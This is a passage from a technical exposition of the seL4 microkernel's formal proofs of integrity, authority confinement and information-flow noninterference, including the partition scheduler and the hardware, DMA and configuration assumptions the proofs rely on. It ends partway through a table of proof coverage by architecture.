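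The gain depends on the processor. The 2013 result concerned 32-bit Arm. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, later built a similar tool for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced that RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof. For 64-bit Arm, the seL4 Foundation has announced proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. By themselves, these proofs concern the C code, so anyone relying on them still has to trust the compiler. A system's builder has to check the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* for the properties that hold on each board.

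Binary verification strengthens the claim that the formal model contains every path that matters, because it replaces a model of C with a model of processor instructions. The real machine can still differ from the new model, but in fewer ways.

### A policy as a labeled graph

Functional correctness describes each system call in full detail, but a system's owner usually wants to know something simpler, such as whether a web browser can alter the payroll records. In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved theorems that answer such questions in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*. They first needed a simpler description of who may do what, because a running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, and seL4 for Arm had 15 types of them.

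Their description has three parts, P = (G, α, u):

- G is the policy, a graph whose nodes are labels and whose edges are kinds of authority. An edge (l, a, m) means that label l may have authority a over label m.
- α is the abstraction. It assigns a label to every kernel object, including threads, pages of memory and endpoints, the objects through which programs exchange messages.
- u is the subject, the label of the thread that is running.

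The model has seven kinds of authority. Read and Write apply to memory, and Send and Receive apply to endpoints. Reset lets a program cancel waiting messages, and Grant lets it send capabilities along with a message. The seventh, Everything, covers any other authority, which the model treats as complete control over the target.

The program that records temperatures might be labeled Recorder and the program that displays them Display, and the page they share could have its own label, Page. The policy then contains (Recorder, Write, Page) and (Display, Read, Page), as well as each program's authority over itself. The Recorder label may cover thousands of objects, but the graph treats them all as one node.

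The policy has to agree with the kernel's actual state. Write auth(s) for the set of triples (x, a, y) in which state s gives x the authority a over object y. Most of this authority comes from capabilities, but page tables and certain other records also provide some. State s conforms to P when

{(α(x), a, α(y)) : (x, a, y) ∈ auth(s)} ⊆ G

and G is well-formed for u. Each program may hold less authority than the policy allows, but never more. The full definition adds similar conditions for interrupts (signals from devices) and for the identifiers that the kernel gives to address spaces.

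A policy is well-formed for the subject u when it satisfies four conditions:

- If (u, Everything, m) ∈ G, then m = u. A program that fully controls another could make it do anything, so separate labels for the two would be pointless.
- (u, a, u) ∈ G for every kind of authority a. A program may reorganize itself as it likes.
- If (l, Grant, e) ∈ G and (m, Receive, e) ∈ G, then G contains both (l, Everything, m) and (m, Everything, l).
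- If an interrupt may send to e, then u may send to e. An interrupt can arrive while any thread is running, and the proof attributes the resulting message to that thread.

The Grant condition matters most because, together with the first condition, it prevents the subject u from exchanging capabilities with any other label. If u could send capabilities through an endpoint from which another label m may receive, the Grant condition would require u to have Everything over m, which the first condition forbids. The same contradiction follows if u is the receiver.

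Sewell and colleagues gave a reason for each direction. A sender that places a capability in the receiver's collection can later withdraw it, so it has some control over the receiver's authority. In the other direction, a message can complete during the receiver's system call, and the receiver would then appear to have created rights that came from the sender. They thought they could relax the condition but knew of no practical need that justified the extra complexity.

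The conditions exclude some reasonable designs. At the time, seL4 had a fast way for a program to call a server and wait for the answer, but it gave the caller so much authority over the server that both needed the same label. Programs that did not trust each other could not use it.

### The two theorems

Let s → s′ mean that the kernel handles one call or interrupt in state s and ends in state s′, where the running thread has label u. The theorem on authority confinement is

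if s conforms to P and s → s′, then s′ conforms to P.

By this theorem, no system call can give any program more authority than the policy allows. Because s′ also conforms, the theorem applies to the next call by the same subject, and so to any number of calls. This answers Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara and file X for an untrusted program. If the graph has no edge from O'Hara's label to the file's label, no sequence of O'Hara's calls can add one.

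The theorem on integrity is

if s conforms to P and s → s′, then integrity(P, s, s′).

The relation integrity(P, s, s′) holds when the policy permits the subject to make every change between s and s′. An object x may change freely if α(x) = u, because it belongs to the subject. An object with another label may change only if a specific rule allows it. For example, if the subject has Send authority over an endpoint and a thread is waiting there for a message, the kernel may put the message in that thread's registers and set the thread running. Memory belonging to another label may change only if the subject has Write authority over it or the kernel is delivering a message there. In the temperature example, no system call by the display program can alter the shared page, whatever arguments it passes.

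Both theorems also assume the invariants that the functional correctness proof already showed to hold in every run. The team proved the theorems about the abstract specification, and refinement carried them over to the C code. Integrity is transitive: if it holds from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂, it holds from s₀ to s₂. The bound on a single call therefore extends to a sequence of calls.

The proof took four months and about 10,500 lines. The 2011 paper estimated the effort at about 10 person-months, which the developers later revised to 7.4. The team had twice failed to prove something similar with take-grant, a classic model of how capabilities spread. One seL4 call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear between them, breaking the conditions for the next step. Comparing each state with a fixed graph avoided the problem.

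Sewell and colleagues found no integrity violations in seL4 and changed none of its code. But an earlier proof had exposed a small number of access-control violations in the kernel's specification. They involved rights that made little sense, such as a read-only capability to a thread, and the developers removed those rights. Refinement alone could not have revealed these errors, because code that matched the specification would have contained them too. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* credits Ryan Barry of UNSW Sydney with later proving integrity on RISC-V.

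The integrity theorem covers every system call with every possible argument, so it supports the claim that no path avoids the check, at least for changes that go through the kernel. It also supports the claim that the check decides correctly, because it compares the kernel's decisions with a policy that people can read. Authority confinement supports the claim about tampering, since it prevents an untrusted program from rewriting the permissions in its own favor. Neither theorem establishes that programs cannot learn secrets. Reading a page leaves it unchanged, so comparing the states before and after a call cannot reveal what a program learned.

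### The secure access controller

Sewell and colleagues applied the definitions to the secure access controller, a device from an earlier case study. It connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which carry information at different levels of classification. It must never let information pass between A and B. A data network, D, and a control network, C, connect the device to the terminal.

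Four components run on the kernel, one of which is a timer. A control program receives the user's requests over network C. A router, which is a complete copy of Linux with millions of lines of code, moves data between D and whichever of A and B the user has chosen. For each switch, a small router manager shuts down the old router, removes all its access, starts a fresh one and connects it to the chosen networks.

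Suppose the user has selected B. The policy gives the router Read and Write authority over B and D and no authority over A. The control program may send messages to an endpoint from which the router manager receives. The policy is well-formed for the timer, the control program and the router, but not for the router manager, which has complete control over other components.

If the timer, the control program, the router manager and the router run in turn, they take the system from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and s₃ to s₄. The theorems limit what can happen from s₀ to s₂, so an intruder who has taken over the control program can send the router manager misleading requests but cannot rewire the device. The theorems do not apply from s₂ to s₃, because the manager has the authority to break any rule. Someone has to prove separately that the manager's code behaves properly, which is feasible because it is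 small.

The theorems apply to the router from s₃ to s₄. Even if an attacker controls its whole Linux system, the router cannot write to A or obtain a capability to A, and nobody has to examine any of the router's code to know this.

If the user asks for network A, the manager changes the device and the old policy no longer describes it. The designers then use a new graph with A in place of B, and check that the state after the switch conforms to it. They also have to prove that no router ever has access to both networks, even at different times. Otherwise a router could copy secrets from B into its own memory, keep running after the switch, and write them to A, although the device obeyed a valid policy at every moment. The manager therefore has to start a fresh router each time.

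After the 2011 theorems, the security argument still needed a proof of confidentiality and a certified initial setup. The team left these for later work, along with the verification of the router manager. The example still shows how a proof about a kernel of about 9,000 lines can limit the damage from millions of lines of unverified code.

### Two routes of mediation

A program on seL4 can access an object through a system call or, if the object is a page of memory, through ordinary read and write instructions. The kernel handles these two kinds of access very differently.

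Most system calls have two phases. In the checking phase the kernel looks up the capability, confirms that it gives enough authority and validates the arguments, without changing anything. In the execution phase it does the work, which can no longer fail. Authority could change between the phases if other code ran in between, but the kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off, and Heiser (2026) notes that the proofs currently apply only to a single processor core. Some operations, such as deleting an object, can take too long to run without a break. The kernel pauses these at chosen points and later restarts the call from the checking phase, so each completed call rests on a recent check.

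Messages are an exception to strict complete mediation, because the kernel can rely on an old check. If a program sends a message before the receiver is ready, the kernel checks the sender's capability and makes the program wait. When the receiver arrives, the kernel saves time by delivering the message without checking again, even though the sender may have lost its capability in the meantime. Sewell and colleagues dealt with this by including waiting senders in auth(s), so a waiting thread counts as having authority even if its capability is gone. The theorems remain true, and the message stays within what the policy allows.

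Every memory read or write depends on a remembered decision, the page table entry that the kernel wrote when it checked the capability. If the kernel had to approve every read itself, the machine would be far too slow to use. The kernel therefore has to meet Saltzer and Schroeder's condition by updating the entry whenever authority changes.

The proofs cover much of this condition. Page-table entries count as authority in auth(s), so an entry that gave a program more access than the policy allows would violate authority confinement even if no capability supported it. The functional correctness proof also covers the clean-up when the kernel deletes an object. One of its invariants is that whenever one kernel object refers to another, the kernel can trace back, directly or indirectly, from the second to the first. The kernel uses these links to find and remove every remaining reference to the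 deleted object.

But the proof covers only the entry in the page table. The machine model omits the copies of entries that the processor caches, and a program could keep reading a page through an outdated copy. Klein and colleagues assumed that the instructions for discarding these copies work correctly and relied on ordinary testing to check them.

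## The seL4 proof that information does not leak

The integrity theorem leaves open whether programs on seL4 can learn secrets. In 2013 Murray and colleagues addressed this by proving a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for the code of a general-purpose kernel. They first had to give the kernel a new scheduler, and the theorem applies only to systems configured in a particular way.

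### The attacker

The theorem concerns a physically secure machine that has one processor and trustworthy hardware and may connect to hostile networks. Murray and colleagues assume that once the startup program has set up the partitions and destroyed itself, all remaining user programs are malicious and work together to move information to a partition that should not have it. These programs may execute any instructions and make any system calls. The attacker also knows the configuration and all the code on the machine, including the kernel's, and lacks only the contents of other partitions.

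The two programs that leaked a key through a shared pool of memory blocks are an attacker of this kind. On seL4 they would have no such pool. A program creates kernel objects from free memory for which it holds a capability, so whether its request succeeds depends on what its own partition holds. The theorem has to establish that programs cannot leak information through any other kernel bookkeeping in the same way.

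### From an access policy to an information-flow policy

Murray and colleagues computed the information-flow policy from the integrity proof's labeled graph, so a system's owner does not have to write a separate one. Their example has two partitions, which can stand for the temperature recorder and its display. Display may read a page of memory in Recorder. Display also contains an asynchronous endpoint, which lets a program send a short signal without waiting for the receiver. Recorder may use it to announce a new reading.

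The computation has two steps:

1. For each partition p, collect the labels that p can directly find out about. These include labels whose memory p can read, and labels whose data the kernel consults during a system call and then reveals to p in the result. This set is the extent of p. The extent of Recorder is {Recorder}, and the extent of Display is {Recorder, Display}.
2. Let p ⇝ q whenever the integrity theorem leaves p free to change something in the extent of q.

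Recorder may change its own page, which lies in the extent of Display, so the policy contains Recorder ⇝ Display. It does not contain Display ⇝ Recorder, because Display may not change anything that belongs to Recorder. Information can therefore flow only from the recorder to the display.

Suppose the designer had used a synchronous endpoint, where the sender waits until a receiver arrives. The sender would then learn when the receiver arrived, so the rules would produce an edge in each direction. The derived policy can therefore permit more information flows than the designer intended, and the theorem rules out only the flows that this policy forbids.

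### The scheduler as a partition

The scheduler seL4 used before this work was known to leak information. When Tate-Gans (2022) asked on the seL4 mailing list what partition scheduling was supposed to prevent, Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, explained the problem. Under ordinary scheduling, a thread can easily find out whether another thread has used up its time. A high-priority thread can therefore signal a 1 by using its whole turn and a 0 by giving up the processor early, and a low-priority thread can read the signal from whether it gets to run. Neither thread needs a capability for this.

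The developers added a second level of scheduling above the first. The kernel now goes through a fixed list of partitions and gives each a fixed number of timer ticks. During a partition's turn, the kernel runs that partition's highest-priority thread that is ready. If no thread is ready, an idle thread runs until the turn ends. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, showed a schedule with three partitions:

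| Turn | Partition | Ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 2 |
| 2 | P2 | 10 |
| 3 | P1 | 5 |
| 4 | P3 | 12 |
| 5 | P1 | 5 |

The information-flow policy treats the scheduler as a partition of its own, called PSched. Because the scheduler decides which partition runs, it can affect all of them, so the policy contains PSched ⇝ p for every partition p. No other partition may inform PSched. If Display could influence the scheduler's choices, information could travel from Display through the scheduler to Recorder. The same route would connect any two partitions, so every policy would permit every flow. The developers therefore had to prove that nothing a partition does can affect which partition runs next.

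Long system calls made this harder to prove. The kernel model contains a stream of interrupts, in which each timer interrupt marks a tick. During a long call, the kernel checks for interrupts at planned pause points, and each check moves the model one place along the stream. The number of checks depends on the data the partition passed to the call, so the model's place in the stream after a single call could reveal something about that data. On the real machine, however, no other partition can observe anything until its own turn. Murray and colleagues therefore merged everything a partition does between one timer tick and the next into a single step, which ends at the next tick whatever the partition did.

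The merged steps describe the order of events correctly but not their exact timing. A system call that begins just before the end of a turn can delay the switch to the next partition, and the theorem does not cover the resulting timing channel.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

The property is the variant of nonleakage that suits seL4's fixed schedule. Two states are equivalent for an ordinary partition p when every object in the extent of p is the same in both. They are equivalent for PSched when they have the same scheduler data, such as which partition is running and how many ticks it has left.

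The set sources(n, s, p) contains the partitions that may inform p, directly or through others, during the next n steps from state s. In Rushby's definition, an action by itself determines who performed it. In a real kernel, the same system call can come from any partition, and the kernel has to look up whose turn it is. The set therefore depends on the state as well as on the number of steps. The property is that for all n and p, and all states s and t that the system can reach,

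if alike(PSched, s, t) and alike(q, s, t) for every q in sources(n, s, p), then alike(p, s′, t′) for every s′ that the system can reach from s in n steps and every t′ that it can reach from t in n steps.

Suppose Display runs, the scheduler (PSched) acts, Display runs again, the scheduler acts again, and Recorder runs last. Working backward from Recorder, the set of partitions that may influence it gains PSched but never Display, because Display may not inform Recorder or PSched. If two starting states differ only in what Display holds, Recorder must therefore end up with the same contents in both runs.

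Write s₀ for the state just after the startup program has finished, and P for the access policy. The theorem is

if s₀ satisfies the kernel invariants, s₀ conforms to P and P is well-formed for every label, only the timer interrupt is enabled in s₀, and s₀ contains permanent copies of all capabilities that cross partitions, then seL4 satisfies nonleakage.

Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for seL4's abstract specification, which is 4,970 lines long, and refinement carried the result over to the C code. On 32-bit Arm, binary verification extends it to the machine code.

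The kernel invariants need to hold only at the start, because every kernel operation preserves them.

The integrity theorem requires the policy P to be well-formed only for the label that is running, but this theorem requires it to be well-formed for every label. With the labels Sewell and colleagues gave it, the secure access controller does not satisfy this theorem's hypotheses, because its policy is not well-formed for the router manager.

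The condition on interrupts exists because the kernel does not isolate the interrupts of one partition from those of another. A disk that belongs to the payroll partition can raise an interrupt while the weather partition is running. The integrity proof attributes the resulting message to whichever program was running, but for confidentiality that message is a flow of information between the two partitions. If only the timer interrupt is enabled, each interrupt reveals only that a tick has passed, which is information every partition is allowed to have.

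Permanent copies deal with the way seL4 destroys objects. The kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability to it. Suppose Recorder and Display each hold one capability to the endpoint they share, and Recorder deletes its own. The kernel then destroys the endpoint only if Display has already deleted its capability. The kernel's behaviour toward Recorder therefore depends on something Display did, although the policy forbids information to flow from Display to Recorder.

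To fix this, the startup program creates an extra container of capabilities, copies into it every capability that crosses a partition boundary, and gives no partition access to it. A partition that deletes such a capability then never deletes the last copy, so the kernel's response depends only on the partition that makes the call. Murray and colleagues proved that the condition, once true, stays true.

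### The proof by cases

The proof uses an unwinding condition that is equivalent to nonleakage. Let r be the partition that runs in state s. The condition is that for all p and all reachable s and t,

if alike(p, s, t), alike(PSched, s, t) and, in case r ⇝ p, also alike(r, s, t), then alike(p, s′, t′) whenever the system can step from s to s′ and from t to t′.

Since s and t agree on the scheduler's data, r is also running in t. The argument then depends on whether r may inform p.

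**When r may not inform p, and p is an ordinary partition**, the result follows from the earlier integrity theorem. The edge r ⇝ p is missing only if r cannot change anything in the extent of p. So whatever r does, s′ looks the same to p as s, and t′ looks the same as t. Since s and t look the same to p by assumption, s′ and t′ do too. In the example, this case covers every step that Display takes while Recorder is the observer, including any system call with any arguments.

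When p is the scheduler and r is not allowed to inform p, the only part of the scheduler's data that changes during r's step is the position in the stream of interrupts. Each merged step ends at the next timer tick, so the new position does not depend on what r did.

When r is allowed to inform p, the integrity theorem does not help, because r is allowed to change what p sees. The proof has to show that information reaches p only from r, the scheduler and p itself. This case took most of the effort, and the kernel's operations needed three kinds of argument.

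- When the scheduler switches partitions, nothing may remain from the partition that ran before. On Arm, seL4 keeps one page of memory that all threads share and that holds information about the current thread. The developers proved that the kernel leaves no old data in this page when it switches. They did the same for the processor's registers and for the idle thread.
- For most system calls, they proved that the kernel reads only data in the extent of the calling partition. They could automate much of this.
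- Signals between partitions were among the hardest parts of the proof. When Recorder signals Display, the kernel has to read the endpoint, which belongs to Display and lies outside the extent of Recorder. Some thread may be waiting there, or none. The developers went through every internal state the endpoint can be in and proved, largely by hand, that the sender sees the same result each time.

This last argument addresses a possible leak that a code reviewer could easily overlook, because the signal goes in a permitted direction and the leak would be in the reply.

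### The channels that the proof uncovered

*Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, September 2012) reported a proof of confidentiality for about 98% of seL4. Confidentiality was impossible to prove for the rest, scheduling and interrupt handling, unless the kernel behaved more like a traditional separation kernel. The developers changed the scheduler's code, but they left the interrupt code alone and required builders to turn off interrupt delivery.

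They also used configuration to close the channel through object deletion. Nobody had explicitly considered this channel before the information-flow proof began, despite years of work on the kernel and a completed proof of functional correctness. The code followed its specification, but the specified behaviour allowed the leak.

Murray and colleagues rewrote the specification to settle every user-visible choice it had left open, and then had to repair the proofs of functional correctness and integrity to match. One choice that could stay open was how the kernel maps its internal numbers for address spaces.

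The developers knew about other leaks from the start. A synchronous endpoint passes information to both sides, and the derived policy permits this. They still had to prove that such an endpoint leaks nothing to third parties.

Murray and colleagues wrote that they found no information-flow problems that required changes to the code. This is true of the leaks that the proof revealed, but it makes the 2011 kernel look better than it was. They had to build the partition scheduler because the old scheduler leaked, and they dealt with the interrupt and deletion channels by forbidding system builders to use the features that caused them. The same kernel still has the interrupt channel if device interrupts are enabled.

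The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months:

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Adding the partition scheduler | 2 |
| Making the specification more precise | 23 |
| Proving the information-flow theorems | 26 |

The proof has 27,756 lines, not counting changes to the specification and repairs to older proofs. Nearly half the effort went into removing open choices from the specification, a step the integrity proof had not required. Murray and colleagues still thought this was much less work than proving the theorem directly about the C code, which they estimated would take more than 25 person-years, though nobody has tested that estimate.

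### The price in function

Programs lose little functionality inside a partition. They can allocate and reclaim memory, exchange messages, pass capabilities and share pages. A partition can even hold a whole modified Linux system with its applications. The restrictions apply to devices, connections between partitions and processor time.

Without interrupts, a device driver has to poll, repeatedly checking the device's registers to see whether anything has happened. This takes up processor time that other threads in the partition could use. Murray and colleagues pointed out that separation kernels commonly work this way, so builders of high-security systems already accept the overhead. It would be a serious drawback for a laptop or a busy server.

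Connections between partitions are permanent. If an operator learns that the display program is hostile, nobody can cut off its access to the recorder's page while the system runs, because the startup program that had the authority to do so no longer exists. The operator has to restart the machine with a different configuration. Complete mediation requires checks against current authority. The theorem satisfies this rule between partitions in an odd way, by keeping authority from changing, so a stored permission has little chance to become outdated.

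The fixed schedule wastes processor time, just as fixed quotas waste memory. The talk's schedule repeats every 34 ticks. If P3 has nothing to do, the processor is idle for 12 of them, about 35% of the time. A network packet for P2 that arrives just after P2's turn has to wait 24 ticks. Lending P3's unused time to P2 would speed things up, but P2 could then tell whether P3 was busy.

Each thread also belongs to a single partition, which complicates services that several partitions share. In the developers' forum discussion *Multiple Domains Per Thread Proof Impact*, an engineer wanted one trusted server thread to run during the turns of all its clients. The replies suggested running a copy of the server in each partition and having the copies coordinate through shared memory. One participant thought this might also make it easier to argue that the server does not pass information between its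 clients. The theorem would not prove that, because it permits information to flow in every direction through memory that all the copies can write.

The theorem shows that a useful system can keep secrets in this sense, but these restrictions limit which systems can rely on it. A builder who needs interrupts, revocable connections or flexible scheduling between partitions still has the integrity theorem, but has no proof of confidentiality.

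### Changeable schedules and 64-bit Arm

The schedule has since become easier to use. For years, developers had to write it in a C file and compile it into the kernel, so changing the schedule of a verified kernel invalidated its verification. In *Runtime Domain Schedules* ("domain" here is seL4's word for a partition), Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2025) proposed letting programs load schedules while the system runs. They gave the example of an aircraft that needs one schedule with its wheels up and another with its wheels down.

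Their design stores several schedules one after another in a single array. Each entry contains a partition and a number of ticks, and the entry (0, 0) marks the end of a schedule. A program with the domain capability can fill in entries and switch schedules by changing the index where the kernel starts reading. The release notes from seL4 (2026) list the feature in version 15.0.0 of March 31, 2026. On June 1, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the seL4 proofs, announced that it had implemented and verified the change. Proofcraft suggested using long turns while virtual machines start up, then short turns during normal operation so that every partition responds quickly.

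Klein and colleagues preserve the information-flow theorem only for systems in which the domain capability no longer exists or nobody uses it. The scheduler, PSched, influences every partition, so a program that chooses between two schedules can send a bit to all of them with each switch. Participants in the forum discussion had already noted that switching leaks information and that the theorem would have to exclude anyone who can do it. A system that sets its schedule at startup and then deletes the capability satisfies the theorem's condition. If an aircraft switches schedules in flight, a trusted component must hold the capability, and someone has to show separately that the component's switches depend only on information every partition may have, such as the position of the wheels.

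Klein and colleagues also considered moving partition scheduling out of the kernel, which would fit the microkernel idea of keeping few mechanisms inside it. They rejected this because the information-flow theorem would no longer hold, and isolation would no longer be a property of seL4 itself.

Each processor architecture has needed its own proof of the theorem. The 2013 proof was for 32-bit Arm. Ryan Barry finished the RISC-V proof in 2021 (announced in *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*). On August 21, 2026, Proofcraft announced the proof for 64-bit Arm, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported.

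The 64-bit Arm result probably covers more of a modern processor than the earlier two. In the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations, the boards with earlier confidentiality proofs run without floating-point support or hypervisor mode, the processor mode for hosting virtual machines. The 64-bit Arm configuration uses both features. Each adds registers, and the kernel must stop one partition from reading what another left in them. The list includes only functional correctness proofs for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.

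On 64-bit Arm, whether s₀ satisfies the theorem's hypotheses still depends on how carefully someone sets up the system. For one 32-bit Arm board, the developers have verified a program that reads a description of the intended capabilities and sets up the system to match. Proofcraft had only started the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm when it announced the confidentiality result.

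## What the seL4 proofs assume

The conditions on the initial state s₀ are hypotheses of the information-flow theorem, so a builder can state them for a particular system in Isabelle and try to prove them. Other assumptions concern whether the formal model matches the machine. These lie outside the logic, so people have to support them with tests, inspection or trust in a manufacturer.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions outside the logic, which concern assembly code, hardware, hardware management, boot code, virtual memory, direct memory access by devices (DMA), and side channels. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, binary verification removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct. If any of the seven assumptions is false, the machine can do something that the model leaves out. For most of them, at least one of the other claims behind complete mediation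 then fails too.

The Foundation treats two other assumptions separately, that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked these proofs correctly. A small independent program can recheck the proofs, and the developers consider the seven items much more likely to cause trouble than these two assumptions.

### Assembly and boot code

seL4 for Arm contains about 340 lines of assembly code, and the versions for other processors contain a similar amount. Most of it takes the processor into and out of the kernel, and the rest operates the hardware directly. Suppose the exit routine failed to switch the processor back to user mode. The user's program would then run with the kernel's privileges, so it could read any memory without a check and overwrite the kernel. Two claims would fail at once: that no path avoids the check and that nothing can tamper with it.

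For these routines, the seL4 developers rely on manual review and testing. According to the seL4 list, at least two research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management elsewhere. Combining such results with the seL4 proofs in one framework is still a research problem.

The boot code, about 1,200 lines, sets up the kernel before the first program runs. The functional correctness proof shows that every kernel operation preserves the invariants, but it assumes that the boot code makes them true at the start. Nobody has proved this for the current boot code. The developers once verified an earlier version, but only down to the executable specification. If the boot code wrongly listed part of the kernel's own memory as free and gave the startup program a capability to it, a program could overwrite the kernel's data through system calls that all followed the specification,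 and the claim about tampering would fail.

In a talk at the September 2026 seL4 summit, Daniel Schwyn proposed making this code smaller (abstract in seL4 2026). The boot code determines which memory and devices the kernel finds and which capabilities it creates. Schwyn would move that work to a separate program that runs first and gives the kernel a map of the machine's resources. This would make the expected starting state easier to specify. The separate program would still belong to the trusted computing base, since a wrong map could cause the same failure.

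### Hardware and address translation

The hardware assumption is that the processor and memory work as the model predicts and within their operating conditions. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) gave Rowhammer as a case where this assumption fails. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows, but the model assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. If the flipped bit belongs to a page table, it could give a program access that the kernel never granted, which amounts to tampering with the monitor's records.

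According to the caveats file in the seL4 source code, the kernel has no specific protection against Rowhammer. However, a builder can arrange physical memory so that flipped bits do not cross a protection boundary. Whoever configures the system is then responsible for meeting part of the hardware assumption.

Hardware management means maintaining the processor's caches, including the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds copies of recently used page-table entries. The proofs assume that the routines for this work correctly and have no other effect on the kernel's behaviour. The developers described what each routine does in the formal logic, but did not prove that the routines match those descriptions.

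An outdated copy of a permission in the TLB could let the display program keep reading the recorder's page after losing access to it. If the kernel later gave that memory to the payroll program, the display program could read payroll data. The hardware would still check every read, but against the outdated permission, so the claim that the check decides correctly would fail. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a formal model of the TLB among its research topics and describes the problem as so far unsolved.

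The virtual memory assumption concerns the kernel's own reads and writes. The proofs cover how the kernel manages the page tables that the hardware uses to translate programs' addresses and protect programs from one another. But the hardware also translates the addresses the kernel itself uses. If the kernel changed a mapping it relied on, a write to one of its own variables could land elsewhere in memory.

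The developers did not model translation for each of these accesses. They assumed that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, identified conditions on the kernel's behaviour that would justify this assumption, and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle checked these proofs but could not check that the list of conditions was complete. The Foundation says that users have to trust the developers on this point, and that assurance is lower here than for the rest of the proof. A missing condition could let the kernel corrupt its own data, which would threaten the correctness of its decisions and its protection from tampering.

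### Devices that write to memory

The proofs assume that only the processor and its memory-management hardware access memory. Many devices, however, use direct memory access (DMA). A network card, for example, writes each incoming packet into memory at an address that the driver has stored in one of the card's registers. For the proofs to apply, DMA devices must be absent or behave properly.

Suppose an attacker takes over the network driver, an ordinary user-mode program with a capability to the card's registers. The driver puts the address of the kernel's code in one of those registers, and the card writes the next packet over that code. The driver used only registers it was allowed to access, and the card's write never went through the processor. If the DMA assumption is false, an attacker can both bypass the kernel's check and tamper with it. This assumption is also the easiest to violate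 in practice, because most fast network cards and disks use DMA.

One remedy is to verify the driver. The Foundation says that drivers for DMA devices can and must be verified for the proofs to carry over. Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois reported at the 2026 summit that his team had verified an existing Ethernet driver in C. They reverse-engineered a model of the device from its datasheet and replaced the seL4 system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. The result therefore depends on the accuracy of the datasheet and the stand-ins. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned at the same summit that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. His group derives device specifications from the hardware's source code, which they can do because they designed an open chip.

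The other remedy is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that checks each device's memory accesses against a table, much as the processor's memory hardware checks a program's. Intel's version is called VT-d, and Arm's is called the SMMU. With a correctly programmed IOMMU, a hostile driver could direct the card only to memory that the table allows. But software has to fill in the table, and the seL4 Foundation reports that none of its verified configurations takes IOMMUs into account.

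A builder who turns on VT-d therefore gains protection against the device but leaves the verified configuration. The seL4 developers tested VT-d on two Intel chipsets. On others, according to the caveats file, the kernel may disable the unit, hang during startup or behave strangely. The kernel also cannot yet use this hardware to control which interrupts a device may trigger, so a builder cannot safely give an untrusted virtual machine control of a device. The Trustworthy Systems group was still working on a clean model of IOMMU support in September 2026.

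### State missing from the model

The developers' paper on the information-flow proof gives an example of a leak the proof could miss. If someone ported seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to make the kernel clear them when it switches partitions, the payroll program could leave a secret in one for the weather program to read. The proof could still hold, because the model would not contain that register.

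The proof rules out leaks through hidden data that the kernel reads, because the strict form of nonleakage does not allow nondeterministic choices that a program can observe. A register that the kernel does not read affects none of these choices, so the proof does not cover leaks through it.

Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons, a developer, found a real channel of this kind on Armv6, the platform for which the developers had verified the kernel. Arm processors have a pair of instructions for updating shared memory safely. The first marks an address, and the second stores a value only if the mark is still there and reports whether it succeeded. The kernel did not clear the mark when it switched threads, so one thread could choose whether to set the mark, and the next could detect that choice by trying to store.

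The team then used a tested model of the Arm instruction set to determine by proof whether any other state of this kind needed clearing. By 2018 they had finished the proof and connected it to the kernel model, but had not published it. The 64-bit Arm proof had to deal with the same danger in the floating-point and virtual-processor registers, which took new proof techniques, as Ryan Barry explained at the 2026 summit. Each such proof strengthens the claim that the model contains every path that matters, but only for the registers the model now includes.

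The side-channel assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the model captures every way information can flow. The developers know this is false because the model omits timing.

### Setting up the system

The proofs must assume correct configuration because the kernel cannot check whether its configuration matches what its owner intended. If the startup program gives the display program a capability to write to the recorder's page, seL4 will allow the writes, and the theorems will hold for a policy that nobody wanted. Placing two programs in one partition can also be a mistake, because confidentiality holds only between partitions and not between arbitrary threads, according to the seL4 Foundation.

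Verified system initialisation reduces this assumption. The builder uses a language called capDL to describe the intended kernel objects and which programs hold capabilities to them. When the machine starts, the verified initialiser sets up the system to match. In the temperature example, the builder could see from a short file that the display program has a read-only capability, without studying the system calls that created it.

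Someone still has to decide whether the description is the right one and check that it meets the theorems' other hypotheses, such as well-formedness.

In a system that changes while it runs, the builder's duties continue after startup. A capability to a mapped page records the address space and the address where the page is mapped. If a builder reuses an address space for a new program without deleting the old page capabilities, a holder of one can still unmap the page from the new program when the same page is mapped at the same address, according to the caveats file. The kernel cannot tell the old mapping from the new one. The authority involved is small, but the old capability still has an effect after the address space has been reassigned.

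A theorem also guarantees nothing about a system that violates any of its hypotheses. Murray and van Oorschot discuss the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, whose trusted developers might want seL4 to isolate memory while accepting some leakage through interrupts. The information-flow theorem assumes there are no device interrupts, so it gives such a system no assurance, even about memory. A weaker theorem may be provable, perhaps by reusing much of the existing proof, but as of 2018 nobody had proved one or knew how much effort it would take.

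### Coverage by architecture

The proofs apply to particular builds of the kernel. The table below shows the proofs' status in early October 2026, combining the Foundation's lists with Proofcraft's announcements.

| Configuration | C code follows specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code follows C | Verified setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
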